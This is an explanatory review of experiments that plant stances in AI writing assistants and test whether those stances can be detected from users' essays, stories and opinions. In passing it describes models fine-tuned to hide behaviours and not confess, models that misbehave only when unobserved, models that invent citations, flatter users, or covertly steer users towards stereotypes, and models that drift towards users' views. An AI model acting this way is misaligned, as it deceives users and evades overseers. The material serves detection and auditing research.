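# Testing whether an AI assistant's values can be read from its users' work, using assistants with planted stances

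## Inferring an assistant's values from its users' work

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and to draft or complete text. Its suggestions can favor some opinions and values over others, whether or not its developer intended this. Indirect detection means inferring those values from user outputs (the essays, stories, budgets or choices that people produce with the assistant's help) without questioning the assistant itself. To test whether indirect detection works, researchers can deliberately give an assistant a known value, opinion or slant, called a planted stance, let people work with the assistant, and check whether an analysis of their work correctly identifies the stance.

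Suppose that two hundred people each write a short essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Each person is randomly assigned one of two assistants, which suggest sentences as the person types. The assistants look the same, but the experimenter has instructed one to favour the ban and the other to oppose it. An analyst then receives the two piles of essays, without seeing the assistants or their suggestions, and counts the sentences for and against the ban in each pile. If one pile has clearly more sentences in favour, the analyst has grounds to think that the assistants differ, since random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of writers disagreed much beforehand. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of nearly this form on whether social media is good for society.

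A single essay provides almost no evidence of the assistant's values, because a writer who argues against the ban may simply oppose it, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups of writers.

### Asking the assistant, or reading its replies

A language model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it behaves, so simply asking an assistant for its views is unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of 12 models on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and had each model predict its own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable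 AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at +0.28. The answers seem to reflect a general picture of AI assistants and very little about the particular model. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

A model's self-reports can be consistent without matching its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times and had 151 people rate samples of the models' open-ended replies. The questionnaire scores were highly stable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only .09. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*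 (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models, even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements.

These studies concern tendencies such as caution and wordiness, and a model might report its opinion on car bans more accurately than how cautious it is. Blandfort and Pawar also cite earlier work in which stated values did predict behaviour in particular settings. But self-report is of little use when somebody has told the assistant not to disclose its values. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, for example, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to steer men and women towards stereotyped occupations without acknowledging doing so.

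A second alternative is to read what the assistant writes to its users. The largest attempt is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which started from 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of February 2025. A language model filtered out the mainly factual conversations, leaving 308,210. Another then listed the values that Claude's replies expressed, in labels of one to four words. The researchers counted as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective inquiry, so advice to reshape an unsatisfying job could count as valuing "personal agency". They found 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Three quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

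Six annotators checked the values that a program had extracted from 80 conversations, and the values matched human judgement in 98.8% of cases. This figure measures agreement between the program and a person reading the same reply. The test was fairly lenient, since the annotators saw the program's answer and reasoning before they approved it. The researchers did not test whether the annotators agreed with one another. They also did not use a value planted in Claude beforehand, so the program and the annotators could have made the same mistakes despite the high score.

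Huang and colleagues describe one way to misread an assistant's values. When a user asks Claude for a prayer, the reply expresses religious devotion, which may reflect Claude's values or only the request. In supportive exchanges where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully establish the underlying values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) comes closer to a test with a known answer because it induced values in models, then used a prompt worded much like the one in *Values in the Wild* to identify values in their replies. However, it tested only the replies, not what users went on to produce with them.

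Reading replies also requires access to the conversations, which the company that runs the assistant usually holds. An outsider may be able to get finished essays or decisions much more easily. However, these also reflect the user's own views, which makes the assistant's influence harder to identify. Randomly assigning users to assistants partly solves this problem, because users' views and requests should be about the same in each group, so differences in their work can be attributed to the assistant. *Values in the Wild* did not compare randomly assigned groups.

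### The chain from stance to inference

An assistant's stance can be detected indirectly, through its users' work, only if the assistant expresses the stance in its suggestions, users accept some of those suggestions, the slant survives into the finished work, a scoring procedure registers it, and the analyst draws the right inference from the scores. Some of the signal is lost at most of these steps.

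Some invented numbers for the car-ban example give an idea of how much. Say that people who write alone argue for the ban in half of their sentences. One assistant favours the ban in 80% of the sentences it suggests and the other in 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If a quarter of the sentences in each essay come from the assistant and the rest stay as they would have been, the finished essays favour the ban in 57.5% and 42.5% of their sentences. The gap has shrunk to 15 points. Uptake, the share of the assistant's slant that appears in user outputs, is then 25%. Now let the scorer take one sentence in five for its opposite. Errors of this kind multiply the gap by 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6:

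observed gap = gap in suggestions × uptake × (1 − 2 × error rate) = 60 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 9 points

Since the terms multiply, the result is zero if any of them is zero. This happens if the suggestions are balanced, if the writers ignore them or edit out the slant, or if the scorer does no better than chance (an error rate of 0.5). Even when a 9-point difference remains, an analyst with a dozen essays could not distinguish it from random variation. In all these cases, the analyst gets the same null result, with no detectable difference between the two sets of essays.

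An assistant's stance may not show in its suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) showed writers an overview of an assistant's supposed values, based on 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Most of the assistant's suggestions were neutral on those values. The paper does not claim that the overview captured the assistant's real values, and it calls capturing them an open problem. Still, an analyst would have found little trace of the listed values in the finished texts.

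Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, report a null result that is unusually informative because they measured several links separately. They had 231 students write peer reviews of business ideas in German. One classroom group got advice from a conventional recommender system. Of the four online groups, one got no help and the other three got sentences suggested by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Gender bias, scored by comparing how often words occur near male and near female terms, did not differ significantly among the online groups.

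The experiment could not show whether students would resist a biased assistant, because the researchers found no significant bias in the suggestions that the students saw from any model. One test did find a slant inside the fine-tuned GPT-2 model, where career words lay much closer to male names than to female ones (an effect of 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2), but a sentence-level version of the test found nothing significant.

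Later links might have failed too. Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge that their task, a business case about ski instruction, is poorly suited to measuring gender bias. The scores were also noisy. With standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6 and 40 to 50 reviews per online group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a true shift of that size would probably have gone undetected.

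Hossain and colleagues thought the earlier null result was probably due to a lack of bias in the assistant's suggestions, so they planted a gender bias and confirmed it in the model's own essays before any student took part. They measured the share of sentences that describe a person as independent and goal-directed, and subtracted the share in essays about women from the share in essays about men. In the model's essays, the gap was 0.343 with the biased instructions and 0.019 with neutral ones. In the students' essays, it was 0.242 with the biased assistant and 0.032 with the neutral one. Because the researchers had already confirmed the model's bias, a null result in the students' essays would have meant that the failure lay somewhere after the suggestions.

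### Sensitivity, specificity and recovery

Measuring how well indirect detection works requires many trials with known answers, including some in which the assistant has no stance. The counts below are invented. Each trial has a separate assistant, group of users and analysis, and all the planted stances are equally strong.

| | Analysis reports a stance | Analysis reports no stance |
|---|---|---|
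| Stance planted (100 trials) | 80 | 20 |
| No stance planted (100 trials) | 10 | 90 |

Sensitivity, here 80 out of 100, is the probability that the analysis reports a stance when the experimenter planted one of a given strength. Specificity, here 90 out of 100, is the probability that it reports no stance when the experimenter planted none. The two figures have to be read together, because an analyst who always reports a stance has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

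A report counts as a recovery only if the analyst correctly identifies the planted stance and its direction. If 12 of the 80 reports in the top row had the wrong side or subject, the analyst recovered the stance in 68 of the 100 trials.

Even a fairly accurate analysis can produce mostly false alarms when stances are rare. If 50 of 1,000 assistants had a stance, the same analysis would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

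Each count in the table is a whole trial, not an essay, so an experiment with a thousand writers and one planted stance adds only one count to the top row, however small its p-value. Published experiments therefore provide little evidence about rates, and most were designed for a different purpose, to study influence on users. Jakesch and colleagues studied what they call latent persuasion, and Hossain and colleagues studied "bias transfer". *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* exposed participants to slanted autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 people and surveyed their attitudes afterwards. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) used an opinionated assistant and interviews with 19 participants to study the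 writing process.

Detection results have to be inferred from what these studies measured, and not every measure is usable. An attitude survey after the task provides information about the writers that an analyst with only the finished work wouldn't have. Comparisons of the texts are more relevant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes a simple case from earlier work by Arnold and colleagues, in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed text predictor and more negative ones with a negatively skewed predictor.

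### Three questions of rising difficulty

A text comparison can answer up to three questions: whether the groups' work differs at all, whether it differs in the planted direction, and whether an analyst who doesn't know a stance was planted can name it.

Some difference is easy to find, at least between work done with and without an assistant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people write paragraphs of political opinion and also edit paragraphs that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had drafted for them. About 10,000 readers rated both versions on 29 dimensions without knowing which was which, and the versions differed on all of them. With AI the writers seemed more confident, better educated and much more optimistic, and the three models mostly shifted the ratings in the same direction. None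 of the models had been given a planted stance. The optimism may reflect something about the models' values, but an analyst who treated any departure from unaided writing as a sign of a stance would have flagged all three.

Checking whether users' work leans in the planted direction is a more demanding test, though the experimenter still knows which direction to look for. Hossain and colleagues predicted that the biased assistant would widen the gap between essays about men and essays about women, and it did. However, students who wrote without an assistant also produced a gap of 0.117 in the stereotyped direction. A slant in the predicted direction is therefore not enough to show that the assistant caused it, because the writers may already have had that slant. When there are only two possible directions, a guess is also right half the time.

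Testing whether an analyst can name the stance without a hint requires a blind test, in which the analyst does not know which stance, if any, the experimenter planted. The analyst must then consider a very large number of candidates. An analyst who tested each of the 3,307 labels in *Values in the Wild* at the customary 5% level should expect about 165 false alarms from an assistant with no stance. A stricter threshold, like the one Röttger and colleagues used for their 29 ratings, reduces false alarms but makes weak stances easier to miss.

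Several candidate values may also fit the same texts equally well. Essays in favour of the car ban could come from an assistant that values clean air, public health, quiet streets or deference to city planners. Essays on factory emissions or late-night bars might help distinguish between these values, but more essays about the ban would not.

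## Planting a stance and checking that it took hold

To count how often a stance is recovered from users' work, an experimenter has to know which stance each assistant expressed. An assistant told to "favour the car ban" may ignore the instruction, follow it for only some requests, or drop it once a user objects. The experimenter should therefore run a manipulation check, which measures the stance in the assistant's own text, and label the trial by that result rather than by the instruction.

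Assuming that every assistant took on its intended stance can distort the score considerably. The invented analysis reported a stance in 80 of 100 trials with a planted stance and in 10 of 100 without one. If the instruction had no effect in 30 of the 100 planted trials, the analysis would report a stance in about 56 of the 70 trials where it worked and in 3 of the 30 where it failed. An experimenter who trusted the instructions would then calculate a sensitivity of 59% instead of 80%. Measured specificity also falls if a supposedly neutral assistant leans one way, because correct reports of that leaning count as false alarms.

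### Planting by instruction

The easiest way to plant a stance is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. The model stays the same, so two assistants can differ by a single word in their prompts, and the experimenter can change the stance from one user to the next.

Jakesch and colleagues planted their two opinions about social media this way, using GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the system added a line before the participant's text and showed the participant only the model's continuation. The line contained the question of whether social media is good for society and an instruction to explain why it is good or why it is bad, depending on the opinion being planted.

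In early trials this worked until a participant argued strongly for the other side. The model's continuations then followed the participant's opinion. This is unsurprising because the model predicts likely next words, and an essay that has attacked social media for four sentences will probably attack it in the fifth. The researchers therefore added another hidden instruction, immediately before the participant's last sentence, to continue the essay with one sentence supporting a specified side. This instruction moved as the essay grew, so it stayed close to where the model began to write.

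In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé planted gender stereotypes, or their opposites, in single-word suggestions. Their assistant offered three possible next words, like a phone keyboard, while people wrote short stories about characters such as a doctor or a new president. For each prediction, the model (Llama 2-Chat 7B) was given an explanation of the task, a description of the character to steer towards (such as a female doctor), two or three sample continuations and the story so far.

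To plant a stance, the researchers needed a model that followed instructions reliably but was small enough to keep up with typing. The server still lagged behind some fast typists, who saw outdated predictions that no longer fitted the sentence. The researchers had logged every suggestion, so they could exclude these moments from their word-by-word analysis. An analyst with only the finished stories could not do this, and would be looking for a stance that some writers had seen less often than the design intended.

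Baumler and Daumé also changed the stance from story to story, because they worried that a person who saw only one kind of suggestion might guess what the study was about. This makes the experiment less like ordinary use, where one person's work over several weeks would usually reflect the same assistant. Anyone analyzing these stories would have to group them by condition instead of by writer.

Both experiments planted strong stances. Jakesch and colleagues chose strong stances to find out how much influence a model could have. When a story's opening didn't specify a character's gender, Baumler and Daumé steered the suggestions entirely towards one gender or the other. They then estimated the effect of milder slants by drawing a straight line between the two extremes, which is equivalent to giving the extreme assistant to fewer writers. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant that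 offers "he" and "she" side by side might affect people differently.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues. They changed the models' stances on some issues but not on many others. Changing the language of the prompt was particularly effective. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a prompt that plants a stance about social media will also work for immigration, and translating a prompt for users in another country may change the stance it plants.

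An instruction to be balanced can also fail, which matters for the neutral arm, where the assistant is supposed to have no stance. Anthropic adds a published instruction on even-handedness to conversations on its Claude website, but not to developers' direct requests to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without this instruction on pairs of politically opposed requests. With the instruction, the model's tone became more consistent across the two sides (from 39.3% to 50.8%), but its helpfulness became less consistent (from 64.3% to 52.4%) because many fully helpful replies became only partly helpful. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%, while a model trained with the paper's own method averaged 78.3%. Testing only tone would have suggested that the instruction worked, and looking only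 at the average would have suggested that it had no effect.

### Planting by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, so the stance becomes part of the model and no longer depends on an instruction. Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but their fine-tuned models did not consistently produce the intended opinion.

Arora and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, with 15 values ranging from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. They started from four public datasets that pair each request with two replies and mark one reply as better. A language model listed the values each reply expressed. To plant honesty, for example, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed honesty and marked that reply as better, even if the other had originally been marked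 as better. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

The researchers applied this to eight open models. Three were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and five were trained further as assistants. For each value, they tried an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning, and the two together. Every resulting model then answered 6,360 requests on 212 political topics, and the researchers counted how often the target value appeared. The table shows the lowest and highest model averages in each group.

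| | Nothing planted | Instruction only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Models trained as assistants | 2.7–3.0% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

In models trained as assistants, the kind people normally use, the instruction accounted for nearly all of the increase in the target value. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of replies expressing the value from about 3% to about 4%. Even with both methods, the most responsive model expressed it in only 56% of its replies.

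These figures reflect fairly light fine-tuning, with a setting that limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. When the researchers loosened this limit and also used the instruction, creativity appeared in 51% of replies instead of 22%, and privacy in 50% instead of 15%. A different training recipe might therefore make fine-tuning look much better.

Some values hardly took hold at any setting. Violence appeared in fewer than 4% of replies and deception in fewer than 10%. The amount of training data explains only part of this. Justice appeared in about half of the replies with 3,590 training pairs, while curiosity appeared in only 14% at the standard setting with 15,758 pairs. When the researchers tried to plant deception in the models trained as assistants, the most common values in the replies included transparency and accountability. They suggest that the models' earlier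 safety training took precedence. The check may also have missed some deception, because a program that labels the values in a reply will label a skillful deception as honest.

A manipulation check depends on accurate scoring. Arora and colleagues had people read samples of the replies that the program had selected for training, and on average the readers found the target value in 77% of them. The figure was 99% for violence, 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. The researchers think that readers expect empathy from any assistant and so notice it only when there is an unusual amount. The same program selected the training replies and scored the finished models, using the same method, so one mistake could affect both stages. For example, if the program misclassifies politeness as empathy, it will select polite replies for training and then score the resulting model as empathetic.

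Planting one value also changed others. Models trained and instructed to express creativity often expressed innovation as well, and models with planted justice often expressed fairness. Models became more validating and used more empathetic language whichever value the researchers planted. Planting honesty, empathy or respect for the law led models to refuse more of a set of 500 harmful requests. Planting creativity led them to refuse fewer, fewer even than models with planted violence or deception. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, so an experimenter who checked only those scores would miss these side effects.

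In a blind test, these side effects could produce a false success. An analyst might distinguish users of a "creative" assistant from users of an unmodified one because the first group's stories are warmer and more reassuring. The analyst would have detected a real difference between the assistants without recovering creativity. Somebody also has to decide, preferably before the test begins, whether "fairness" counts as a correct answer if the planted value was justice. Using instructions alone may not avoid these side effects, since Arora and colleagues measured the changes in refusals and validating language only in models that had both an instruction and fine-tuning.

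### Checking the text that users receive

Models' self-reports are unreliable, so a questionnaire is a poor way to check whether the stance took hold. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared ways of measuring political stance in Gemma-3-12B-IT, using politicians' social media posts from 10 countries. The stance in the model's multiple-choice answers matched the stance in its direct responses in only 59.8% of the usable cases. The researchers caution that such disagreement does not necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable. For a detection test, though, the relevant stance is the one in the text users receive.

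Jakesch and colleagues checked the suggestions that participants had seen. They mixed a sample of them into the sentences from participants' posts that raters were already labelling. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences suggested by the model supported the intended view and 8% were balanced. When the model completed a sentence that a participant had begun, only 62% of the results supported the intended view, and another 19% argued that social media is both good and bad.

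The participant's opening words probably explain much of this drop. After someone types "Social media is harmful because", the model can hardly continue with praise. If people who disagree with the planted stance begin more sentences on the opposing side, the stance is weaker for them. It was weaker even though the model was receiving both hidden instructions.

The difference also affects the calculation of uptake. If each suggestion scores +1 for supporting the intended view, −1 for supporting the opposite view and 0 otherwise, the full sentences average between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how many of the remaining 6% argued the opposite. The completions average only between 0.43 and 0.62. If an analyst used the full-sentence average for all suggestions, users would seem to have resisted a slant that many of them never saw at full strength.

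Wambsganss and colleagues did not try to plant a bias in their language models, and the models' suggestions to students showed no measurable bias. They had fine-tuned two of the models on 11,925 student reviews, extending a collection they describe as non-biased. They found no difference in the students' reviews, and nevertheless present this as a case in which bias in language models does not transfer to students' writing. The result is no evidence about whether indirect detection would find a real slant. At most, it provides a few trials in which the models had no stance and the analysis correctly found none.

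Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ran a much stricter check on AuditBench models. Other researchers had fine-tuned each of these models to have a particular hidden behaviour, then trained it not to confess. Kane and colleagues wanted to use the models to test a detection method, so they first screened 13 of them against two preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than Qwen3-14B, the model all 13 came from, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

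Seven of the 13 models passed. A comparison with the original model is needed because a high rate alone does not show that the fine-tuning caused the behaviour. If a model flatters users in 60% of its replies and the original does so in 55%, the fine-tuning has added little.

Meeting the requirement on the confidence interval also takes a fair amount of data. If a model shows the behaviour in 60% of replies and the original does in 35%, the difference is 25 points. With 100 replies from each, the interval runs from roughly 12 to 38 points, and the model fails. With 1,000 replies from each, the lower end rises to about 21 points, and it passes.

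The models that passed included one that is sceptical of laws on AI, one that withholds help that could harm animals and one that invents citations. The six that failed included models meant to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests or promote themselves, or to flatter users in plausible ways. These failures are discouraging for indirect detection, which would be most useful for slants that readers overlook.

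However, a model can fail the screen and still have the planted stance. A model that shows a behaviour in 45% of replies, when the original never does, would fail the first criterion. The scoring may also have missed subtle slants. For the model with Russian sympathies, the judge (another language model) was told to give a score of zero to a balanced answer with a neutral or Western-aligned conclusion, so it could have missed a slant that affected only which facts the model mentioned. An experimenter who keeps only the models that pass will have a reliable answer key, but will probably be left with the stances that are easiest to detect.

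Some planted behaviours appear only in particular circumstances, so the check has to reproduce them. One AuditBench model gives uncritical praise to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Kane and colleagues also trained five models of their own to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. In that situation, one of them ignored obvious dangers in a user's request. The team tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal its behaviour, with 100 replies for each, and the results did not distinguish these models from models without the hidden behaviour. If an experimenter checks such an assistant in one setting and gives it to users in another, the answer key can list a stance that those users never encountered or omit one that they did.

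### Drift towards the user

A stance that passes the check at the start of a conversation may still weaken later. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4o on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service, and instructed the model to oppose the opinion each participant had given beforehand. Two of the researchers read a set of the model's opening arguments covering all the topics, and every argument took the intended side.

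The researchers analysed 166 conversations, each at least ten minutes long. After each one, they gave the model the full conversation and had it rate its agreement with the debated proposition on a five-point scale. Its rating had changed by an average of 1.19 points when it had no personal information about the participant, and by 1.48 points when it did. Without that information, the average gap between the model's rating and the participant's shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. The participants' own opinions changed little more than those of people who had only read a fixed statement. On average, the model moved towards the middle of the scale but did not change sides.

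The exact size of the drift is uncertain because the final rating is again a model's self-report. But the researchers also had GPT-4.1 label any change of stance between successive messages in each conversation, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with about 90% of the labels. When participants gave a logical argument, appealed to emotion or told a personal story, the model's stance changed about 40% of the time. Changes became rarer as the conversations went on.

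This drift could remove a good part of the signal an analyst needs. In the car-ban example, one assistant favoured the ban in 80% of its suggested sentences and the other in 20%, a gap of 60 points. A model that starts at the end of a five-point scale is two points from the middle, so a shift of 1.2 points toward the middle removes 60% of its slant. If half the users in each group disagree with their assistant, and it shifts this far with all of them but not with the rest, the assistant in favour of the ban averages 71% and the one against it 29%. The gap falls to 42 points, and the analyst needs about twice as many essays to detect it with the same reliability.

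The real loss could be smaller or larger. Jiang and colleagues tested only models that opposed their users, in a debate where the users had good reason to push back. Someone who wants help with a report may never argue with the assistant. But a model that gives way to users who disagree may also agree more strongly with users who share its stance. The assistant's text would then increasingly reflect the user's opinion, which an analyst has to separate from the assistant's stance.

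A single check before the experiment cannot detect any of this. Hossain and colleagues confirmed their planted gender bias in essays that the model had written by itself. Such a check reveals a failed instruction before anyone recruits participants, but the experimenter also needs to sample what the assistant wrote early and late in its work with users, separated by whether the user agreed with the planted stance. Asking the users is a poor substitute, because the participants in the debates noticed that the model had moved towards them but perceived a much smaller change than the researchers measured.

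Repeating the instruction throughout the conversation, as Jakesch and colleagues did within each essay, might keep the stance steadier. But it would make the assistant less like one with an unplanted slant, which has no hidden reminders to keep that slant in place when a user objects.

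## How users take up or resist a planted stance

A stance in an assistant's suggestions can enter the finished work in three ways. Most simply, the user may keep a suggested sentence. The user may also borrow an argument and reword it. For example, someone who reads that a car ban would speed up deliveries might ignore the suggested sentence but write their own about delivery vans. Finally, the user's opinion may change. The stance can then appear in sentences on points the assistant never raised, and perhaps in later work done without the assistant.

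Researchers can use an experiment's logs to trace accepted text word by word. Without the logs, they can't tell who wrote which sentence in a finished essay, so anything they count in the essays will combine the three effects.

### Accepted and typed sentences

Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write at least five sentences each on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without an assistant, and the rest had one that was either favourable to social media or critical of it. 500 judges labelled the sentences. Unassisted writers argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. The researchers report that writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and that writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

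These multipliers come from a logistic regression, so they apply to odds (the number of sentences that make a claim divided by the number that don't). Doubling the odds raises a share of 28% to about 44%, and one of 38% to about 55%. The shares can't have doubled, because 38% would have become 76%, and a group with that many critical sentences would have had a much lower average score than the researchers found.

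Sentence scores ranged from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). Each assistant moved the average score about 0.29 toward its own stance, compared with the no-assistant arm, which is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The average scores of posts written with the two opposed assistants therefore differed by about 0.58, or a full standard deviation.

The suggestions had an average slant of between 0.43 and 0.86 on the same scale, depending on how many were full sentences. The posts shifted by 0.29, so uptake was roughly between a third and two thirds, compared with the quarter assumed in the car-ban example.

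Much of the shift probably came from accepted text. Writers typed 63% of their sentences without accepting anything, wrote about 25% together with the model and accepted 11.5% whole. If the accepted suggestions were as slanted as the ones the judges rated, and replaced sentences like those in the no-assistant arm, they would account for 0.20 to 0.25 of the 0.29 shift. The rest would have come from sentences writers typed themselves. This estimate probably overstates the effect of accepted text, because writers accepted more from an assistant that agreed with them, and some of them would have argued for that side anyway.

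Acceptance also varied a lot between writers. About one in four accepted none of the model's text, so the stance could appear in their posts only through borrowed arguments or changed opinions. One in ten had the model write more than three quarters of the post.

The effect was larger among participants who wrote quickly. The assistant shifted the average score by 0.38 among those who finished writing in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took 5.9 minutes on average, so they had a reason to accept whatever was on the screen. They chose their own pace, so the slower writers may also have had firmer views. Even so, the shift for someone who writes carefully about a subject they care about is probably closer to 0.20 than to 0.38.

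The slant was present from the first sentence and stayed about equally strong. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant did not influence people mainly through new arguments, since persuasion should build up gradually. The evidence isn't decisive, because text accepted from the assistant would also produce a slant from the first sentence.

Writers without an assistant usually began with favourable remarks and ended with critical ones. Writers with the critical assistant followed the same pattern but were more critical throughout. An analyst who scored only the conclusions would therefore find criticism even in posts written without an assistant.

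### Opinions after the task

The participants' opinions shifted less than their posts. In the survey after the task, 35% of the unassisted writers said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction (d = 0.19). Part of the difference between the posts and the survey may come from measurement, since a single survey answer is noisier than an average over five sentences.

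A post can thus support the assistant's side more strongly than its author does. This is a problem for researchers who want to know what people believe, but it helps indirect detection, because a sentence that a hurried writer accepted without believing is still evidence of what the assistant suggested.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports that people expressed attitudes closer to the assistant's position after writing with its slanted autocomplete. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and, according to Science News, the use of standardized tests in education. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that people who did not accept the suggested text also shifted.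 This figure is second-hand, from a news digest, and can't be converted into the units that Jakesch and colleagues used without the spread of the answers.

The researchers also presented the assistant's suggestions as static text, which influenced people less than the working assistant did, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift. They conclude that part of the shift arises because the assistant leads people to include its views in their own writing. Jakesch and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which accepting a suggested sentence can help to change the writer's mind. They draw on a psychological theory that people without firm opinions infer them from their own behaviour.

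An analyst who sees only finished work can use a change in a person's opinion only if it affects what they write. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people shortly after the task and left open how long the change in opinion lasts. If it lasts for weeks, a person's later unassisted essays would also contain some of the slant, which would make them a poor baseline for judging the essays that person wrote with the assistant.

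### Stories that lean the other way

The posts about social media moved enough that each group's average favoured its assistant's side. This does not always happen. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a phone, 340 of them with suggested words and 74 without. Four of the seven story openings let the writer choose a character's gender. One was about a wedding and had two versions, with a character named either Joe or Sherry.

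The table shows how often the writers chose the less stereotypical gender, as a percentage of the stories that specified a gender. The percentages are calculated from the ratios that Baumler and Daumé report.

| Character and less stereotypical choice | No assistant | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner: a woman | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| New president: a woman | 6% | 3% | 30% |
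| Doctor: a woman | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Joe's partner: a man | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Sherry's partner: a woman | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Suppose an analyst receives only the doctor stories from the last column. Most of the doctors are men, so the analyst might conclude that the assistant prefers male doctors, although the researchers had instructed it to suggest women. The analyst could detect the planted stance only by comparing these stories with the others. Women make up 45% of the doctors in these stories, far more than the 14% in unassisted stories or the 12% in stories written with the opposite suggestions.

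A balanced assistant would cause the same mistake. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested male and female detectives equally often, only about 25.5% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. An analyst who expected a balanced assistant to produce balanced stories would therefore report a stance the assistant didn't have.

Writers given anti-stereotypical suggestions made significantly different choices from writers with no assistant in every row except Joe's. They wrote about more female doctors and fewer male presidents, and for the detective's partner and Sherry's partner they chose the less stereotypical option more often and the other less often. The increase in female presidents narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 29 people wrote about Joe without an assistant, so the null result there is weak evidence that the suggestions had no effect. But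 writers rejected the suggestion of a same-sex partner more often for Joe than for Sherry.

If every suggestion had followed its instructions, the two sets of suggestions would have differed by 100 percentage points. The difference between the stories ranged from 17 points for Joe's partner to 33 for the doctor and the detective's partner, so uptake was about 17% to 33%. This is mostly lower than in the posts about social media. Baumler and Daumé suggest this may be because stereotypes are harder to shift than opinions, or because single words influence writers less than whole sentences do.

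The study's procedure may also have reduced uptake. Participants read in the instructions that accepting suggestions very quickly and writing with nothing else could affect their pay, and 28.5% of those with an assistant saw a further warning after letting it write more than 90% of a story. People who use predictive text on their own phones get no such warnings.

The stereotypical suggestions never made a significant difference compared with unassisted writing. Only 6% of the presidents in unassisted stories were women, so the suggestions could hardly lower that share. A strongly slanted assistant can therefore have almost no detectable effect compared with people writing alone, if those people already have the same habits. Comparing it with an assistant that has the opposite slant would make its influence much easier to detect.

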